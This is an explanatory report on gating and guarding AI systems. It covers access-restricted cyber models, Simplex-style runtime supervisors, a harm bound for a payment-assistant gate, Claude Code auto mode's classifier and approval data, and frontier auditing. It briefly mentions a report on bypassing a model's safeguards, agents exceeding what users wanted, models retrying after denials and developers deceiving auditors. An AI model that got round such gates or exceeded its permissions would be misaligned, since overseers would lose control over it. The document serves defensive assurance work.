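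In July, Google DeepMind (2026) reserved a specialised model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, for governments and trusted partners, who use it through CodeMender, which finds and repairs software flaws. Giving people a repair tool instead of a model that answers any question also limits what a dishonest partner could do with the access. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had not published its selection criteria. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* now offers early access to such models to priority defenders, including governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. The current model is Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*.

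A provider can close or repair this kind of gate after it fails. HLTH (2026) reported in early July that Anthropic had restored access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after temporary restrictions under US export controls. The restrictions followed an Amazon research report on ways to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic worked with Amazon and the US authorities to strengthen the safeguards. Although the restrictions also cut off honest customers, nobody could have withdrawn a model this way once users had downloaded it.

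### Who can check each gate

These designs differ in who is able to test them and in whether they still work once users have the weights:

| Gate | Who can check it | What it assumes about the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Learned password (SudoLM) | Anyone with access can try prompts, but nobody can try them all | Users cannot retrain the model |
| Removable modules (Roland and colleagues) | The developer can measure what remains with a module off | The developer keeps the removed modules |
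| Adjustable controls (Vanagas and colleagues) | Someone with the weights can use probes; customers see only answers | Users never get the weights |
| Secret swaps (El Feghali and colleagues) | Anyone can download the model and attack it | The weights can be public, but the key must stay secret |
| Classifier and verified identity (Wybitul, and Anthropic's programme) | The provider, and outsiders it invites | Users never get the weights |

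Outsiders who can only send requests have little means of detecting masking, and Vanagas and colleagues hoped to give them a method. They predicted that if a configuration only masked knowledge, some of that knowledge would reappear when they combined the configuration with another restriction. On the search half of their questions, masking and reappearance had a correlation of 0.88, which seemed to strongly confirm the prediction. On the held-out half, the correlation was −0.39 and not statistically significant, so they reported that the method had failed.

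For commercial services, the most useful outside checks come from testers with special access. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate the model's abilities and safeguards. An ordinary customer can read the published criteria and test whether the service blocks a particular request, but cannot measure how often the classifier misses dangerous requests or check which users the provider has admitted.

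A gate in the service also works only if people can't get the same dangerous abilities elsewhere. If open-weight models match today's restricted ones in hacking during 2027, as Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre expects, a thief could use one without passing an identity check. Roland and colleagues suggest that developers could delete the modules for dangerous subjects before publishing a model. That would work only for developers who choose to do it, and only for abilities confined to those modules.

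## The safety argument for a model and its gate together

The payment company mainly needs to know how often a wrong payment will reach the bank, which depends on the language model and the gate together. Its auditor cannot show that the model will never produce a request for a wrong payment. Aircraft engineers have long used complex parts that nobody can fully verify, pairing them with simple parts that keep them within safe limits. They can then have more confidence in the pair than in the complex part alone.

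### A simple supervisor for a complex program

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two sorting programs. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program is correct but cannot prove the same of a fast one. They can still use the fast program if a small component, itself proved correct, supervises it. This component lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, remove or change anything in it. It then checks the order in one pass through the finished list. If the order is wrong or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is therefore always correct, whatever faults the fast program has.

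This works because checking a sorted list is much easier than sorting one. With an aircraft or a car, we often can't check whether a command is the right one, so Sha proposes checking only whether the machine could still recover after carrying out the command. In this design, called the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the machine. A decision module monitors that controller and hands control to a simple, verified one before recovery becomes impossible.

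Suppose a car is driving towards a wall, and its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. At speed $v$ and distance $d$ from the wall, it can stop in time if

$$v^2 \le 2 \times 8 \times d$$

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a decision module that calculates what would happen if the complex controller stayed in charge for one more interval and the simple one then took over. If a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and needs 25 metres to stop, it is still safe when the wall is 26 metres away. But if the interval is a tenth of a second and the complex controller keeps its speed, the car will then be 24 metres from the wall, too close to stop. The module therefore has to brake now. It needs information about the brakes and the distance, but not about how the complex controller works.

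The complex controller can be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 fighter at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Auto GCAS system then levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce runtime assurance, the general name for systems that check and correct a controller while it is running. In a case study in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), such checks provably prevented collisions between F-16s, although the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

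The Boeing 777 uses a similar idea. Its normal flight-control software is complex, and its backup follows the older 747's control laws, which had been in service for more than 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal software should keep the aircraft in conditions that the backup could handle.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the supervisor gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the work when the main controller changes. This matters to a company whose supplier releases a new language model every few months. But the guarantee holds only if the supervisor works. Sha says engineers have to verify that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always runs in time, and that it does its job despite every fault the design allows for.

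The payment gate has an easier job than an aircraft's backup, because it can simply hold the invoice.

### Guards for AI that nobody can verify

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, apply this reasoning to AI. Many developers try to make the AI itself reliable through training, fine-tuning and testing, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the trustworthiness perspective. Their own dependability perspective is to trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts, called guards, that engineers can assure conventionally. Strong assurance requires a thorough understanding of how a component works, which they consider infeasible for learned models.

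How well a guard can work depends on the information it needs. If an unmanned aircraft is safe as long as it stays inside a set area, its guard can check its position with ordinary navigation equipment. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a system "assuredly guarded". A self-driving car's guard has to recognise pedestrians and road signs, which usually takes machine learning, so the guard is hard to assure too.

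The payment gate is more like the aircraft's guard, because it compares account numbers, amounts and signatures with the company's own records. A rule such as "deny forged invoices" would make it like the car's guard, because only a person or another model can judge whether an invoice is forged.

### A bound on harm per task

Suppose "harm" means that money goes where it should not. If every payment passes through the gate, harm can happen in only two ways. Either the model proposes a payment that the rules forbid and the gate wrongly lets it through, or a payment that the rules allow turns out to be harmful. Let $F$ be the event that the model proposes a forbidden payment during a task, $E$ the event that the gate lets a forbidden payment through, and $A$ the event that a permitted payment does harm. The chance that at least one of two things happens is never more than the sum of their chances,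 so

$$\Pr(\text{harm}) \;\le\; \Pr(F)\,\Pr(E \mid F) + \Pr(A)$$

Here $\Pr(E \mid F)$ is the chance that the gate errs on a task in which the model has proposed a forbidden payment.

Now suppose that a supplier runs the assistant for many companies and handles a million tasks a day. With illustrative rates, the bound gives:

| How the harm happens | Chance per task | Harms per day |
|---|---|---|
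| A forbidden payment gets through | 10<sup>-3</sup> × 10<sup>-4</sup> = 10<sup>-7</sup> | 0.1 |
| A permitted payment does harm | 10<sup>-5</sup> | 10 |

The gate lowers the limit on the harms the model could cause from 1,010 a day to 10.1, although the model itself is as unreliable as before.

Almost all the remaining harm comes from payments that the rules allow. Making the gate ten times as reliable would lower the total only from 10.1 to 10.01, while halving the harm from permitted payments would lower it to 5.1. At the same rates, the payment company, with 36,000 invoices a year, would have about one harmful payment every three years.

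Splitting the argument this way also reduces the number of tests needed. By the rule of three, 3,000 test tasks without a forbidden proposal are enough to show with 95% confidence that the model proposes a forbidden payment in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. If the gate blocks all 30,000 forbidden requests sent straight to it, that would show that it lets through fewer than 1 in 10,000. Testing the combined rate of 1 in 10 million directly would take about 30 million tasks. The reduction is related to Butler and Finelli's exception for rarely consulted systems, because the gate faces a forbidden request in only one task in a thousand. Splitting the argument doesn't reduce the testing needed for permitted payments. Showing that they do harm in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks takes about 300,000 tasks whose outcomes someone has checked.

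Test results also justify more confidence in the gate than in the model. If a tester knows nothing else about a system and sees no failures in $n$ hours, the odds of another $n$ hours without failure are about even. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if engineers start out 95% confident that the system has no faults, the same $n$ hours without failure make another $10n$ likely. Engineers may be able to reach that initial confidence in a gate short enough for people to read, but they cannot reach it in a language model.

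The bound applies to whole tasks, so a model that keeps trying after a denial raises the gate's error rate per task. If the gate errs independently on 1 request in 10,000 and the model makes 20 forbidden requests in a task, the chance that at least one gets through is about 1 in 500. The company should therefore limit the number of attempts per task.

### When the model and the gate miss the same cases

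The bound holds even if the model's and the gate's failures are correlated, but calculating it requires the gate's error rate on the forbidden payments that this model proposes. That rate may be much higher than the gate's error rate on a tester's examples.

Suppose the gate is a second language model that reads the same invoice and lets through 1 in 10,000 of the tester's forbidden requests. If the covering notes that fool the assistant also fool the gate half the time, forbidden payments cause 500 harms a day instead of 0.1.

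Bloomfield and Rushby call it "simplistic" to multiply two failure rates as if they were independent. They see no feasible way to confirm that two components fail independently. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that duplicate systems remain vulnerable to shared design faults, which are common in learned components. It recommends using different kinds of algorithm or sensor.

Data from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) show how much two checkers can overlap. Claude Code is a programming agent that used to ask its user to approve many of its commands. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. To compare the two, researchers had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The agent never ran these commands. The classifier judged them too:

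| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Person allowed it | 800 | 110 |

People caught 14.6% of the dangerous commands that the classifier caught, but only 5.2% of those it missed. If the agent had needed approval from both, 110 dangerous commands would have got through, compared with 116 for the classifier alone. If people's misses had been independent of the classifier's, about 100 would have got through. People therefore added little, partly because they caught few commands and partly because they tended to miss the same ones as the classifier.

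The best remedy for shared errors is a gate that relies on different evidence than the model does, such as the list of approved accounts. A model-based gate can also avoid some shared causes of error. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations or the documents it has read, so the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. Both are Claude models, however, and may still miss the same problems.

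A simple gate also allows a different argument. Bloomfield and Rushby call a guard "possibly perfect" if its assurance is so strong that it may well contain no faults, and they think such guards can support very strong claims about the whole system. Suppose engineers estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance that the gate has any fault, and assume the worst, that a faulty gate lets everything through. Whether the gate has a fault does not depend on which invoice arrives, so it is much easier to justify multiplying the chance of a fault by the model's rate of forbidden proposals. The average is again 0.1 harms a day, but in this case there will almost certainly be no harms, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of up to 1,000 every day.

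That level of confidence is hard to justify even for a short program. Mellafe Zuvic's first payment checker and the simple path check that Leong tried were both short, and both had faults.

### Harm that the rules allow

No company can write down every kind of harmful payment in advance, but the Command Gate theorem also covers types of action that nobody thought to list. Unforeseen kinds of harmful payment still matter among the actions that the list allows. The bound counts the resulting harm separately, so the company can measure it and try to reduce it.

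The assistant's narrow purpose helps engineers identify its hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this is realistic for a system with a specific function, but that a general-purpose model could do harm in too many ways. In one established method, engineers ask what would happen if each output were late, wrong or missing. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding questions for AI, such as what would happen if an output were a lie. For the payment assistant, these questions might lead engineers to consider duplicate invoices, inflated prices and goods that never arrived. The company could then write a rule for each, if it has a reliable record to check.

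The company can also limit the damage from each mistake. If all ten harmful payments a day are below the £5,000 limit, they cost at most £50,000 a day. Lowering the limit to £500 would cap the daily loss at £5,000, but clerks would have to approve many more payments.

Being able to undo an action also helps. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without consulting the classifier, partly because users can review those edits in the project's version history. A bank transfer is harder to undo, but the company could hold each payment for a day so that clerks have time to cancel it.

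### People who approve by habit

Many gates rely on a person's approval, and people who approve requests all day may stop reading them. Claude Code's users approved 97% of its permission requests, which alone does not show carelessness because most of the commands were probably safe. But in the experiment with dangerous commands, the testers caught only 13.6% of them. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

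Suppose the model makes a forbidden request in 1 in 1,000 tasks, and the gate misses the same share of them as the checkers in the experiment did. At a million tasks a day, human checkers would let through about 864 harmful actions and the classifier about 110. Both numbers are far above the ten that come from permitted payments, so permitted payments are the main source of harm only when the gate catches nearly all forbidden requests.

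Under the payment company's rules, a large payment to an approved account becomes permitted once a clerk approves it, so any harm from a mistaken approval counts as harm from a permitted payment. If 1 in 10,000 tasks sends a clerk a fraudulent payment, clerks receive 100 a day. They would let 86 through if they caught 13.6% of them, and ten if they caught 90%.

The clerks' real figure could well be better than the testers', because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic, which was testing its own product, still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

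Asking for approval less often should help. When Claude presents a plan instead of a single command, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste, but they suggest people pay attention when the question seems worth answering. If 5% of the payment company's 36,000 yearly invoices exceed £5,000, its clerks need to review only about seven payments per working day. The company can also measure how well they check payments by occasionally adding a test forgery to the queue, much as the researchers did.

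### Strict gates and the temptation to loosen them

People may remove a gate that often blocks legitimate work. During the development of Auto GCAS, which automatically pulls an aircraft up to keep it from hitting the ground, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. Its designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. They had test pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, they decided that the system should normally step in only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid a crash, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted.

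Many Claude Code users have loosened their gates. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

If the payment supplier's customers bypassed the gate for a quarter of their tasks, forbidden payments could cause about 250 harms a day instead of 0.1, and no improvement to the gate could offset the increase.

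A slightly more lenient gate can be safer in practice if people bypass it less often. The first stage of auto mode's classifier is a fast filter, and a slower second stage reviews what the filter flags. In Anthropic's tests, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless commands and missed 6.6% of the real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Both stages together blocked only 0.4% of harmless commands but missed 17% of the real cases. That 17% comes from 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. If the filter alone annoyed people so much that they bypassed it a quarter of the time, about 30% of such actions would get through, compared with 17% for the two-stage version if nobody bypassed it.

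A denial is also less annoying if work can continue. When auto mode blocks a command, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task, and a person has to step in only after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. Bloomfield and Rushby describe another way to reduce interruptions, used in nuclear power stations. A limiting system keeps the reactor within safe bounds, so the emergency shutdown system, which has the strongest assurance, rarely has to act. Similarly, the payment company could have a second model send doubtful proposals back to the assistant before they reach the gate. This model would not need strong assurance, since the gate would still check every payment.

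Loosening the gate should require permission. If changing the list of approved accounts requires a second signature, changing the payment limit should too. Auto mode partly restricts loosening by ignoring user rules broad enough to allow any command, but users can still leave auto mode.

### What an assessor would check

An assessor has to check the evidence for each rate in the bound, and whether that evidence still describes the system in use:

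| Rate | What to check | What would make the finding out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden proposals | The tests used the same model, instructions and temperature as the live system, with enough independent samples | A new model version, new instructions or a new tool |
| Gate errors | Every route to the bank passes through the gate, and its rules match the company's policy | A change to the gate, its records, or who can edit them |
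| Harm from permitted payments | People checked a random sample of completed payments | A higher limit, new kinds of supplier or new kinds of fraud |

Engineers traditionally write safety cases by hand, which is too slow for software that changes every week. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI 2026) proposes a "living" safety case that software updates continuously. Each claim becomes a record containing an identifier, a description, a metric, the metric's value, the evidence and the context in which the claim holds. The evidence includes a cryptographic code for the exact file tested. When developers combine components, software combines the components' records according to set rules and blocks the release if the result breaks the safety policy.

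For the payment assistant, one record might contain the claim that a certain model, with certain instructions, proposes forbidden payments in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. If the company switches to a new model, the code no longer matches and the claim lapses. A gate error rate measured on the old model's requests would lapse too. A proof that the gate denies every payment to an unlisted account would still hold, because it doesn't depend on what the model proposes.

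The assessor should also question the rules for combining records. Zhao considers two voting models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and suggests the lower score as a conservative estimate for the pair. But if the pair succeeds only when both models are right, and they fail on different inputs, its score could be as low as 0.4. A rule like this therefore needs its own evidence, unlike the sum in the bound on harm, which is always valid.

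Certification of an application built on a language model must also allow for several acceptable answers to one request. *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications*, by Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, replaces the single expected output of conventional tests with a set of compatible behaviours, each of which leads to its own further checks. For example, if the payment assistant receives a suspicious invoice, it may hold the invoice or ask a question. If it asks, the next check might be whether the question went only to the company's clerks. An accredited laboratory gathers evidence about the model's original training, its adaptation to the task, its answers in use and whatever it produces, such as a payment order.

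Developers often keep their training data secret, so the scheme allows different combinations of evidence. In one example from Bena and colleagues, evidence about training and adaptation is enough for a certificate, even with no evidence about the system's answers. The payment company's assessor should not accept that combination, because all three rates in the bound concern what the system does in use.

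The company also depends on the developer of the model, whose internal practices its own assessor cannot see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors examine leading AI developers as whole organisations. They define four levels of assurance:

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | Obvious problems with one system, while relying heavily on what the developer says |
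| 2 | Months | Whether the developer follows its stated policies, and whether the tested model is the one in use |
| 3 | Several years | Most concealment, with full access and continuous monitoring |
| 4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, even by a well-resourced developer |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They considered level 3 very difficult at the time and level 4 infeasible. They loosely estimated that level 1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and level 2 would cost $1 million or more.

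They also warn that an audit can be accurate about the system examined and still mislead. A developer may run riskier versions of a model than the one it submitted, and safe components can form an unsafe system. Turning on a new tool or relaxing a filter can change the risk without changing the model. They therefore want each finding to come with a list of its assumptions and to expire automatically when one of them stops being true.

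An ordinary payment company could not commission such an audit, so it would have to rely on one that the developer had arranged. Its own assessor would have to examine the gate, the records behind it and the completed payments, because an audit of the developer would not normally cover them.
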